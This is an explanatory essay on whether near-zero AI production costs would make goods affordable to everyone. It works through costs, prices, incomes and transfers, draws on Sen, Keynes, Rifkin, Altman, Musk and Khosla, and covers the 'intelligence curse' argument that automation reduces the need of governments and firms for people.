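# Would near-zero production costs from AI make material abundance affordable for everyone?

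## What it means for goods to be cheap and for people to afford them

If AI systems and robots did most of the work in an economy, the cost of making one more unit of many goods could fall close to zero. Some people conclude that this would bring material abundance, a condition in which everyone can obtain ample food, housing, energy, health care, transport and other goods, even if nobody decided to share. Others reply that people with no income cannot buy even cheap goods, and that their share depends on governments, taxes and the goodwill of owners.

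A good that is cheap to produce is not necessarily affordable, because affordability also depends on who is buying it. The economist Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) made this distinction for food. It describes starvation as "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat", which can happen whether or not the country has enough food. In a 1985 lecture, *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen used the term acquirement problem for the question of how a person gets command over goods, whether by growing them, by earning a wage and spending it, or in some other way. He called the set of all the bundles of goods that a person can legally acquire, given what they own and what they can exchange it for, that person's entitlement.

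About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Food output that year was only slightly below that of 1942 and well above that of 1941, when there was no famine, according to the London Review of Books in its review of Sen's book. War spending had pushed up food prices while the money wages of landless labourers did not rise, and in some areas the amount of rice a wage could buy fell by two thirds within months. Bengal is an imperfect guide to a world of falling prices, since prices there rose. The Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973 is a closer comparison. Drought ruined the local harvest and with it local incomes, but output in Ethiopia as a whole held up. Food could have reached Wollo but did not, because people there had no money to buy it, and some food even left the province.

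A good can also become affordable to more people even as its price rises. UNICEF (2026), with four other UN agencies, reported that the average cost of a healthy diet rose from 3.44 to 4.28 dollars per person per day between 2021 and 2025, in dollars adjusted for differences in local prices. Over the same years, the number of people who could not afford that diet fell from 2.97 billion to 2.69 billion, presumably because incomes rose. In Africa, however, affordability got worse, and two thirds of the population cannot afford such a diet.

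### Costs, prices and incomes

*Production and costs*, a chapter in CORE's textbook, uses a small brewery to explain marginal and fixed costs. An extra keg of beer costs the brewery $120 in hops, labour and other inputs. This is the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit once the capacity to produce exists. The brewery also pays $2,000 a month in rent, which is a fixed cost because it stays the same however many kegs the brewery fills. Building a factory is also a fixed cost, as is training an AI model, which a company must pay for before anyone can use the model.

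The price a buyer pays need not equal the marginal cost. If the brewer charged the marginal cost of $120 a keg, sales would cover the hops and labour but not the rent. At $140, each keg carries a markup of $20 (the amount by which price exceeds marginal cost), and selling a hundred kegs a month covers the rent. Suppose new machinery cuts the marginal cost to $12 and the rent stays the same. The brewer could sell a hundred kegs a month at $32 each and still break even. If customers had no other supplier, the brewer could instead keep charging $140, for a markup of $128. *The Firm and Its Customers*, a unit from the same family of textbooks, treats the price as determining how buyers and owners divide the gains from trade.

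Opportunity cost is the most valuable alternative that people give up when they use resources for one purpose. In CORE's example, a brewer could have earned $70,000 a year as a teacher, so that forgone salary is a cost of running the brewery even though the brewer pays it to no one. Opportunity costs would remain however advanced automation became. A field planted with wheat cannot also hold houses, and a government that spends a billion dollars on free transport cannot spend the same money on hospitals.

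Whether people can afford goods also depends on their real income, which is their money income measured by what it will buy. American households' average income before taxes rose 6.4 percent in 2025 while consumer prices rose 2.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), so their real income rose by about 3.7 percent. On a different official measure, which Equitable Growth (2026) reported, real income grew 2.1 percent overall in 2025 but only 1.5 percent for the poorest fifth. Falling prices also raise real income. If all prices halve and someone's pay stays the same, that person can buy twice as much. But falling prices only multiply the purchasing power a household already has, so a household with no money income would still have no real income.

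A household with no wage and no property can still obtain goods through a transfer. The UN Statistics Division defines a transfer as a transaction in which one party provides a good, service or asset to another and receives nothing in return as a direct counterpart. The definition covers both cash and goods, whether from the state or from private givers, so it includes child benefit, a parcel from a food bank and the money that parents send to a student.

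### Software, food and land

The word "goods" is too broad here, because cheap production means different things for a computer program, a loaf of bread and a building plot.

Nearly all the cost of software is in writing the code. Anyone can copy it, and one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Marginal Cost Controversy and its missing solution* uses software to illustrate an old problem. One more download costs basically nothing, but if the price were zero, sales couldn't recover the cost of writing the program. Either buyers pay more than the cost of an extra download, or somebody else covers the cost of writing the program.

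Firms can also produce more food whenever they want, but eating uses it up. A second loaf needs more flour and heat, so its marginal cost can become very low without reaching zero, and a loaf that one household eats is not available to another. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy built around such goods and distinguishes a low price per unit from low total spending, which is price times quantity. If bread became 90 percent cheaper and people bought ten times as much, they would spend the same amount as before. They would be better off, but baking would still use as much of the economy's resources, leaving no more for other uses.

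Land is in fixed supply. Nobody can manufacture another plot in the middle of a city, so machines have no production cost to reduce, and the rent depends on how much people will pay to be there. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar distinction between information, design, analysis and many other kinds of mental work, which could become very cheap at the margin, and land, energy, physical resources and human time, which stay limited.

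Most things people buy combine parts that differ in how cheaply they can be produced. A flat combines a building, which robots might put up cheaply, with land, which they cannot make. Watching a film at home takes a copy of a file, which costs almost nothing to make, but also a screen and electricity.

### A household that spends $30,000 a year

Suppose a household's yearly basket of goods costs $30,000. Of this, $6,000 is land rent, the part of its housing cost that pays for the location and not for the building. The other $24,000 goes on things that firms can reproduce: food, clothes, the building itself, transport, medical care. If the price of the reproducible part falls by a fraction *d* and the household goes on buying the same things, the basket costs

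$6,000 + $24,000 × (1 − *d*).

| Fall in price of reproducible part | Reproducible part | Land rent | Whole basket | Land rent as share of basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | 20% |
| 90% | $2,400 | $6,000 | $8,400 | 71% |
| 99% | $240 | $6,000 | $6,240 | 96% |
| 100% | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 100% |

Cutting production costs by 90 percent saves the household $21,600 a year. Cutting them by 99 percent, another tenfold improvement, saves only $2,160 more. Eliminating them entirely would save a further $240, and the basket would still cost $6,000.

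The numbers in this example are invented, but $30,000 is a plausible frugal budget for the United States. American households in the lowest fifth by income spent an average of $37,935 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their average income before taxes was only $18,125, including Social Security, food stamps and other public payments, though people can spend more than they earn for a time by using savings or borrowing. A fifth of the budget is probably too much for land alone in a typical household, because shelter took about 21.5 percent of the average household's spending, and that pays for buildings as well as land. If land rent were $3,000 instead of $6,000, the basket would cost $5,700 after a 90 percent fall in the price of everything else, and it could not go below $3,000. The example also holds rent constant, but rents could rise or fall as other things became cheap.

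Falling costs would affect three households differently. The first has a small pension of $10,000 a year, which buys a third of the basket today. After a 90 percent fall, it would buy the whole basket with $1,600 left over. The second has no wages but owns the land it lives on, so it pays no rent and would need only $240 a year after a 99 percent fall. The third has no wages, savings or property, so it cannot afford the basket at $30,000 or at $6,240 unless someone gives it money or other support.

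### Three claims that sound alike

People can agree about what AI will be able to produce and still disagree about what a household with no money could afford. Disagreements about AI and abundance often seem to be about whether the technology will work.

Low prices alone would make goods affordable for the pensioner and anyone else who keeps even a modest income. Goods whose price reaches zero, as some software's already has, are affordable for everyone. But a household without any income would still need money as long as one necessity has a price. Elon Musk's talk of an "age of abundance" for everyone, which Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported from a White House event, leans toward the view that low prices would suffice, although the report couples it with a universal high income, which goes beyond low prices.

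A more careful claim is that a household with nothing would still need help, but a tiny transfer would be enough. This looks strong for reproducible goods, which would cost $20 a month after a 99 percent fall. Land rent brings the bill to $520 a month. Whether the transfer is tiny therefore depends a great deal on land and very little on the last advances in robotics. It also depends on how rich the givers have become by then.

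The remaining claim, common among writers who think politics decides who benefits, is that a plentiful life for everyone needs a large and lasting political settlement. It would have to be large in the number of people it covers as well as the sum each receives, because if most households lost their wages, most of the population would need support, rather than a poor minority. It would have to last because rent and food must be paid for every month. A household that lives on transfers needs them again next year, from whoever holds the money then, unless it has received an asset that yields an income.

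### Cost, price, income, transfer

Whether cheaper production lets a household live well depends on four steps, and if any of the first three fails, more depends on the fourth.

For people to afford more, costs have to fall for the goods they buy, and at every stage of supplying them. UNICEF and its partner agencies attribute 70 to 75 percent of what consumers pay for food to what happens after it leaves the farm. If harvests became free and nothing else changed, grocery bills would fall by at most 30 percent.

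For lower production costs to make goods cheap, prices have to fall too. Song's model assumes competition among sellers, which forces prices down to the cost of production, but Song warns that firms with market power could keep prices up even as their costs approached zero.

People need income to buy even cheap goods, and aggregate figures can make their prospects look worse or better than they are. Workers' share of national income can shrink without workers becoming poorer. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites a scenario from Anthropic's economists in which that share falls from 60 to about 45 percent by 2030, but the economy grows a third larger than it would have been without AI, so total pay is almost the same as it would have been. Aggregate gains can also hide losses for some households. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in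 Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which automation raises total consumption but lowers it for low-skilled households with little wealth, because they own few assets and their pay remains exposed to automation.

Transfers have to make up whatever the household still lacks. Sen thought rich countries already relied on them more than people realized. Writing in 1981, he believed unemployment in Britain and America was high enough to have caused widespread starvation without social security. He credited the system's guaranteed minimum with preventing it, not the countries' high average incomes.

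## The case that cheap production would be enough

Optimists make two arguments that AI could let everyone live well. Some think prices would fall so far that people would need hardly any money. Others accept that a household with no income would still need a transfer, but think the economy would be so large that the transfer would take only a tiny share of it. On either view, achieving this would not require winning a major political fight over distribution.

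### Wages at every stage of the supply chain

The argument from prices starts with firms' costs. A builder pays bricklayers and buys bricks. The price of the bricks covers wages at the brickworks as well as clay and gas, and the price of the gas covers the wages of the people who drilled for it. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, expected AI to make goods cheaper "because labor is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain".

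Suppose every firm in a supply chain spends 60 cents of each dollar on wages and 40 cents on supplies from the firm before it. Wages at the last firm make up 60 percent of the finished product's cost. Wages at its supplier add 24 percent, and wages one stage further back add 9.6 percent, for a total of 93.6 percent. Over five stages, the total is about 99 percent. Replacing the workers at the last firm alone therefore removes at most 60 percent of the cost, while replacing them at all five removes nearly all of it. This is why optimists want robots in mines, power plants, building sites and lorries as well as AI in offices.

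The 60/40 split favors the argument too much because it leaves out interest, profits, and rent for land and mineral rights. If those payments take 10 cents of each dollar at every stage and wages take 50, wages add up to 83 percent of the final cost when every stage is counted. The other 17 percent goes to owners and would not disappear just because machines did the work.

Robots cost money too, but other robots could build them. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 today, of which $10,000 is materials and energy and the rest is people's work. Now let robots do that work, and suppose that building one robot uses up a tenth of another robot's working life. The price *P* then has to cover the materials plus a tenth of a robot:

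*P* = $10,000 + 0.1 × *P*, so *P* is about $11,100.

In an example with invented numbers, if a robot works for 20,000 hours before it wears out, the cost of an hour of its time falls from $2.50 to 56 cents. The materials would also get cheaper once robots mined and refined them. If the materials for each robot cost $1,000, an hour of robot time would cost less than 6 cents. Optimists think costs would keep falling this way until little was left except energy and raw materials.

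On the podcast People by WTF (2025), Elon Musk told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that AI and robots would mine the resources to make chips, solar panels and more robots. Once they could "complete that cycle", he said, production would separate from the money economy. Musk did not think everything would then be free, and he called energy "the true currency" because a government can't legislate it into existence. When Kamath suggested that solar-powered satellites would make energy free too, Musk answered that nobody can really store wealth anyway, only numbers in a database.

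The last step is competition. The first brewer or builder to automate has little reason to cut prices. But once rivals can rent the same robots, a firm that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to one that charges slightly less, and prices will fall until they just cover costs and a normal return. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, the $24,000 a year that the household in the earlier example spends on goods that firms can reproduce would fall to $750 after ten years and $23 after twenty. This calculation excludes the household's $6,000 of land rent, and Altman's own example of a cheap house also leaves out the price of land, because robots build the house on land the buyer already owns.

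AI itself has become cheaper even faster. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). The price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. This is good evidence that some kinds of mental work can become extremely cheap, but much weaker evidence that physical work such as digging clay or laying bricks can.

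### Keynes, Rifkin and Altman

The hope that technology would end scarcity is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes thought humanity might by then have solved "the economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on, if there were no important wars or increase in population. He thought people might still work 15 hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy doing nothing.

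Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by being better off than others. He thought absolute needs could be met in full, but relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. When most optimists talk about material abundance, they mean meeting only absolute needs.

Keynes's essay bases its prediction on ordinary compound growth, not on costs near zero. His only proposal for paying people whom machines had replaced was to share the remaining work as widely as possible. He expected larger and larger groups of people to escape from need until a person's duty to their neighbour changed, since it would still make sense to earn money for others after it had stopped making sense to earn more for oneself. That comes close to the later argument that the rich could easily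 look after everyone else. In Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, the economist Kaushik Basu judged the prediction of abundance and leisure "far off the mark".

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology and the economy, made marginal cost the centre of the argument in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). In a newspaper article on the book's thesis, *The Rise of Anti-Capitalism* (2014), he argued that competition had driven firms to cut costs so far that many goods were becoming nearly free and leaving the market. Music went first, when Napster let millions of people share songs in 1999, and newspapers and books followed. Rifkin expected sensors, data networks, solar power and 3-D printers to do the same to energy and manufacturing, and to bring much of economic life to near-zero marginal cost within two decades, by about 2034.

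Rifkin's successes are mostly goods that people can copy. He conceded that solar and wind equipment is expensive to install, and that only the energy it then produces is cheap. Once firms could no longer profit from providing things, he expected a "collaborative commons" of cooperatives, sharing networks and nonprofit organisations to provide them, alongside a smaller capitalist market. To show that nonprofits could support themselves, he cited a study of 34 countries in which they got about half of their revenue from fees, 36 percent from governments and 14 percent from philanthropy. But a commons that relied on fees would not reach a household with no money.

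Altman's 2021 essay argues for redistribution as well as cheap production, though it is sometimes remembered as an argument for cheapness alone, perhaps because of its title. Altman warned that most people would end up worse off than today if public policy did not adapt, and proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, private landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash, and every adult citizen would receive a payment in dollars and shares. This would be a large political settlement, since over ten years the tax would move about 22 percent of each large company from its existing owners to the public.

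Altman was less definite later. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that there were many ways in which simply driving down the cost of intelligence might have "the desired effect", but also that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". The essay suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 Altman did not think anyone knew what to do about the balance between labour and capital.

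### What Musk predicts

Musk has made the boldest forecasts. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist, "Money won't matter in 2036" (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He reasoned that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, so they will have no use for it if robots and AI supply more of these than anyone could consume. He allowed that people would need money until then, that the road would be "bumpy", and that a world war or a massive pandemic could prevent this outcome. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed only "if the politics permits", according to Lichtenberg's *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026).

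The argument also assumes that human wants are limited. Musk told Kamath that people can only eat so much food, and that AI and robots would eventually run out of things to do to make humans happy and would start working for one another. If so, a good could become free even if it still cost something to produce, as long as supply exceeded everything anyone wanted, just as nobody can charge for one more breath of air. Keynes also assumed that absolute needs are limited.

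Musk also predicts deflation, a general fall in prices, for a separate reason. He describes inflation as a race between the money supply and the output of goods and services, and said in November 2025 that output would probably be growing faster than money within three years. Economists usually write the relationship as

*M* × *V* = *P* × *Y*,

where *M* is the amount of money, *V* is how often each dollar changes hands in a year, *P* is the price level and *Y* is output. If output grows elevenfold while the money supply and *V* stay the same, prices fall by 91 percent. Musk treats this as simple arithmetic. It is, so long as *V* does not change, but it concerns the average price of everything and not the price of each necessity.

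When The Economist's editor asked what people without jobs would live on, Musk called for the Treasury to issue people cheques rather than relying on falling prices in his answer. He said there would be a "universal high income", a phrase Hilotin traces to a 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. The editor objected that this would cause inflation. Musk replied that the government could create the money and prices would still fall if output grew faster than the money supply.

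Suppose an economy has $100 of money, which people spend once a year on 100 units of goods at $1 each. Robots raise output to 1,100 units, and the government creates $400 and sends it to people without jobs. With $500 to spend on 1,100 units, the price falls to about 45 cents. The people who held the original $100 can now buy 220 units, more than twice as many as before, and the people who received the new $400 can buy 880.

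So Musk is right that such payments need not raise prices or make anyone poorer than they are now. But they do change who gets the goods, because without the cheques, the holders of the original $100 could have bought all 1,100 units. Creating money for some people transfers goods to them from others, as a tax would, and a government has to decide to do it. Musk's prediction therefore depends on a decision to share, which he expects to be easy. In the same interview, he guessed that he would pay "many trillions" in tax himself, and said that taxation would become somewhat irrelevant too.

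He has also given different accounts of whether people would still earn wages. In July 2026, he said AI would be able to do any job better than any person. *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that at the White House in September, he predicted that jobs would change as they always had, like those of the people who once calculated bank interest by hand. He also promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room had. If people do lose their wages, what they can afford will depend almost entirely on the cheques.

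### How light became almost free

The best historical precedent for a collapse in prices is artificial light. In the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus used a light meter to measure the glow of a wood fire and of a Roman lamp burning sesame oil. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* explains that he was trying to track the price of light, which people have always wanted, through every technology that has supplied it. He expressed the price in hours of work. The amounts below, reported by Human Progress, are for 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

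| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours | The same in everyday units |
|---|---|---|
| Paleolithic (wood fire) | 58 hours | Nearly six ten-hour days |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | Most of a morning and afternoon |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours | Less than half a second |

From 1800 to 1992, the price of artificial light, measured in working time, fell by a factor of 45,000. It halved about every 12 years, much slower than the two years Altman asked readers to imagine, but the decline lasted nearly two centuries.

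Prices measured in working time fall when wages rise as well as when light gets cheaper, and a person without a job gains nothing from higher wages. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives a British series that avoids this problem by measuring the price in inflation-adjusted pounds. A million lumen-hours cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, a 16,000-fold fall. Running one ordinary 60-watt bulb for five hours every evening would cost about £53,000 a year at the medieval price and about £3.40 at the 2023 price, which somebody with a very small pension could easily afford.

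The price of light fell mostly because people switched from candles to gas and kerosene and then to electricity, and less because candles improved. The fall also took heavy spending on fixed costs. Kestenbaum and Goldstein, who interviewed Nordhaus for American public radio, describe how Thomas Edison needed a power plant to make his bulb useful, and needed J.P. Morgan and other investors to pay for the plant. The plant first lit a square mile of Manhattan in 1882. So investors paid for expensive equipment that made each extra hour of light very cheap, and customers got most of the benefit.

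Light also fits the idea that people can have enough of something. A day's work bought about ten minutes of light in ancient Babylon and about 20,000 hours in the 1990s. Nordhaus told Kestenbaum and Goldstein that people were by then "saturated with light". Few people in rich countries think about the cost before switching on a lamp.

The price of light has fallen by more than 99.9 percent, which shows that a necessity can become that much cheaper. Even so, Our World in Data notes that many people still live without light at night, and that the poorest can afford little or none. They need a connection, a lamp and some money, and a price that seems negligible in Britain can still be more than they can afford. Light is also only one item in a household's budget, so its fall in price doesn't show that the prices of all necessities would fall that far together.

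### A small share of a much larger economy

Someone can doubt that every necessity will become nearly free and still be optimistic. If the economy grows enough, the cost of supporting everyone will be a tiny share of its output.

Suppose a country produces $1 trillion of goods and services a year and spends $100 billion of that, or 10 percent, on guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. If output doubles and the guarantee still buys the same things, it takes 5 percent of output. After *n* doublings it takes

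10 percent ÷ 2ⁿ.

Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year and spends a tenth of it on a guaranteed minimum. After five doublings, output would be $32 trillion a year and the same guarantee would take about 0.3 percent of it. The people paying for it would have $31.9 trillion left, compared with $900 billion at the start. People who would fight hard to keep a tenth of their income might not mind losing one dollar in 320. This works only if what the guarantee buys stays fixed rather than rising with average income.

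How soon it would happen depends on growth:

| Growth of output per year | Time to double | Five doublings | Sixteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 175 years | 560 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 36 years | 116 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 5 years | 16 years |

At the growth rates Keynes had in mind, a fixed minimum standard of living would take well over a century to become trivially cheap. The argument therefore matters to people alive today only if AI greatly speeds up growth.

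According to a calculation that circulates in the debate about AI and inequality, American billionaires could give every person on Earth $500,000 by donating 1 percent of their wealth if that wealth first doubled about 16 times, making it roughly 70,000 times larger.

Newer figures give nearly the same result. The Institute for Policy Studies (2026) counted 935 American billionaires at the end of 2025, with a combined $8.1 trillion. One percent of that is $81 billion, or about $10 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Raising $10 to $500,000 takes a 50,000-fold increase, which requires sixteen doublings. Fifteen would give each person about $330,000, and sixteen would give about $655,000.

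This is fantastical at normal rates of growth, but the billionaires' wealth grew by about 21 percent in 2025, from $6.7 trillion a year earlier, according to Common Dreams. At that pace, it would double every 3.7 years, and so 16 times in a little under 60 years. That pace is a poor guide, however, because the number of billionaires also rose, from 813 to 935, and because their wealth consists largely of shares, whose prices can go up without anyone producing more food or houses.

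The calculation only works if $500,000 still buys what it buys now. Giving that much to everyone would take about $4,100 trillion, more than thirty times what the world produces in a year. So the purchasing power of the billionaires' wealth has to grow 50,000-fold, and the economy has to be able to supply the goods. If it could, the gift would be generous. Someone who invested the $500,000 and earned 4 percent a year above inflation would have $20,000 a year at today's prices without touching the original sum. That is two thirds of the $30,000 budget for the whole household in the earlier example.

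Charity on this scale looks much further off than a national guarantee. Five doublings reduce the cost of the national floor from 10 percent of output to a third of 1 percent, but raise the billionaires' gift only from $10 a person to $320. Giving 10 percent of their wealth instead of 1 percent would save only about three of the 16 doublings. If growth is slow or stops after a few doublings, governments in rich countries could support their own citizens cheaply long before American billionaires could support the world with 1 percent of their wealth.

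The blogger Scott Alexander made a cautious version of this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, published on Astral Codex Ten around the end of 2024. He was responding to the claim that AI would freeze today's inequality in place, because nobody could work their way up and everyone's investments would grow at the same rate. He wrote that "maybe" the world after the Singularity, a period of runaway growth driven by AI, would be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity would let even the poor live like kings. In the same sentence, he linked to what he called a strong objection.

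Alexander also described what such growth would do to small savings. If everyone received a basic income of $50,000 and investments grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who saved half of the payment would have $25 million at the start of the second year. He offered this as a thought experiment about new kinds of inequality, with a deliberately extreme rate of return. But it also suggests that people might not need transfers every year, because a single payment could grow into an asset that supports its owner.

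Alexander expected help from governments as well as charity. He thought it "pretty likely" that governments would step in, since voters who tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth might be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. By early 2026, he sounded more confident that the extreme outcomes mattered most. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he described capture by oligarchs as "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between total annihilation and infinite plenty.

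### What each argument assumes

Both arguments depend on the four steps from production to a household's table: cost, price, income and transfer. They lean on different ones.

| Step | If falling prices are to be enough | If a small share is to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Machines replace labour at every stage of supplying every necessity, and nothing essential stays scarce | Output doubles many times, and the extra output includes the things poor households need |
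| Price | Competition passes the savings on, or supply exceeds everything people want | Necessities do not become dearer as the rest of the economy grows |
| Income | Everyone keeps some income or savings, unless every necessity becomes completely free | People may lose all their wages, but somebody else receives the gains and could share them |
| Transfer | Nobody needs one | A government or wealthy owners make one, it reaches everyone, and it lasts for as long as people need it |

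High markups would weaken the argument from prices more than the small-share argument. The small-share argument could still hold, because the profits would make the people expected to fund the transfer wealthier. Its weak point is that it depends on their willingness to pay. A transfer that costs 0.3 percent of output is affordable, but households receive nothing until someone with the money or the power to tax decides to provide it.

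## The case that politics decides who benefits

Many people who doubt that abundance would reach everyone accept that the technology could produce it but doubt that the gains would be shared. They think ordinary people have shared in past growth partly because governments and firms needed them, and that automation would end that need.

### Khosla's condition

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects about as much from AI as Musk does, but in July 2026 he told Musk that money would stop mattering only if politics permitted it. That March, he had predicted that AI would be able to do 80 percent of jobs from about 2030, and that by 2040 an income of $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today, including housing and health care (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*). Lichtenberg describes him as treating the technology and the political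 will to share its benefits as two entirely separate problems.

Khosla had explained why in a 2024 essay, Khosla Ventures' *AI*. He argued that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor gave people better tools, but AI could replace most of the work they do for a living. Labour would then lose value relative to capital and ideas, and capitalism left to itself would probably produce both abundance and wider inequality. He thought a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, would be affordable. He calculated that 5 percent growth for 50 years could bring output per person to about $1 million a year.

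He expects the 2030s to be "really chaotic", but he trusts voters to force a settlement. "Capitalism is by permission of democracy," he told Fortune, and if it leaves 80 percent of the population behind, "they will revoke capitalism". In his essay, he also predicts that abundance will make people more willing to share. But he worries that politics could prevent the abundance altogether, if established organisations resist it or politicians exploit fear of AI.

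This confidence assumes that people whose work nobody needs could still end capitalism against the wishes of those who own the machines. That is doubtful even now for most of the world's people, because they don't live in liberal democracies.

### Why governments and firms have needed people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through profits and taxes, and can threaten the organisations' hold on power.

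Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's schooling, and the schooling raises that person's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government collects an extra $15,000, so even a government that cared nothing for children would have a reason to pay for the schooling. If a machine can do the adult's job better for less money, the schooling adds nothing to earnings, and the government collects no extra tax and would need another reason to pay for it.

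Firms have had similar reasons to treat workers well. Drago and Laine mention technology companies that give their engineers free meals and do their laundry so that rivals don't hire them away. Governments have also needed healthy and capable people to fight their wars.

Workers could threaten to withhold their work because other people needed it. If a factory earns its owner $1 million a day and a strike would stop it, a pay rise that costs $200,000 a day is much cheaper for the owner than a long strike. If robots run the factory, the owner loses nothing when people walk out. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) draws on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to argue that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely to prevent unrest, which threatened industrial production and their own safety.

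Under full automation, machines could do every task in production at least as well and as cheaply as people. Investing in people would then bring no return, and strikes would pose no threat. If machines could also police the streets and fight wars, a government would need neither its citizens' taxes nor their service. What people received would then depend on the law and on the goodwill of whoever controlled production. The law would offer limited security, because those in control might be able to change it.

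Firms might not always need customers, and so might not need people to have an income. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. If it converts the factory to make robots, the robots can grow the food and tend the garden, and the family no longer needs anyone to buy a car. Drago and Laine similarly expect companies to sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another. Owners would have no reason to give people money just to spend in the owners' shops, since the owners could keep the goods instead.

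Carvalho presents the collapse of support for ordinary people as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He thinks a series of short-sighted adjustments to the new economy could be enough to cause it, without any conspiracy. It could also happen without a few AI companies dominating the world. If AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, those companies would lose much of their power, but the owners of land and robots would still have little need for workers.

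The argument is much weaker if automation stops at 95 percent of tasks. Workers who did the remaining 5 percent could halt production by striking, and might have more leverage than any union today, although they might use it only for themselves. Governments also help people for reasons other than needing them. Moral beliefs have changed over the past few centuries, and rich countries can afford kinds of help that would once have bankrupted them. Automation would make such help even cheaper, so someone could accept Drago and Laine's whole argument about leverage and still believe the small-share argument.

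### Governments that live on oil

No country yet has machines doing all the work, but some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals and therefore depend less on taxing workers. Drago and Laine named their theory after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

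They give the figures below for every place except Alaska.

| Place | Public income from resources | What ordinary people get |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of state revenue, from oil | Public services, backed by a fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Alaska | About two thirds of the money legislators can spend freely, from a fund built on oil | A dividend of $1,000 each in 2026 |
| Oman | Resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
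| Equatorial Guinea | About the same as Oman | Infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | About a third of state revenue, from mining | 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 |

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, describe two opposing predictions about oil-rich governments. Some researchers expect rulers to buy their people's loyalty with generous welfare. Others expect them to keep the oil money, because they can grow rich without a healthy or educated population.

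A government that does not need its people's taxes may support them or neglect them, and the amount of money it has does not determine which. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, had similar resource income per person, and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Sultan Qaboos of Oman expanded public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the wealth and most people stayed extremely poor.

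Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states to stay in power when they face a credible threat of revolt. They think this explains most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, where Qaboos came to power in the middle of a rebellion. The Gulf evidence counts against the simplest version of the bargaining argument, in which people win benefits because the economy needs their labour. Foreign workers do much of the labour there, but the most generous benefits go to citizens.

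It fits the broader version, though, since the rulers were still making concessions to protect themselves from a threat. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work in an automated economy. A ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them when the fear passes, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts much easier to detect and defeat. Carvalho cites evidence that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these helped suppress it.

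Norway's government had different reasons to share. It puts oil money into a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services. The fund invests abroad. Under a fiscal guideline, the government spends about 3 percent of the fund's value in an average year, roughly what it expects the investments to earn after inflation. Three percent of the fund's $300,000 per Norwegian is $9,000 a year. The money goes into the general budget, so people receive it as health care, schooling and pensions rather than cheques.

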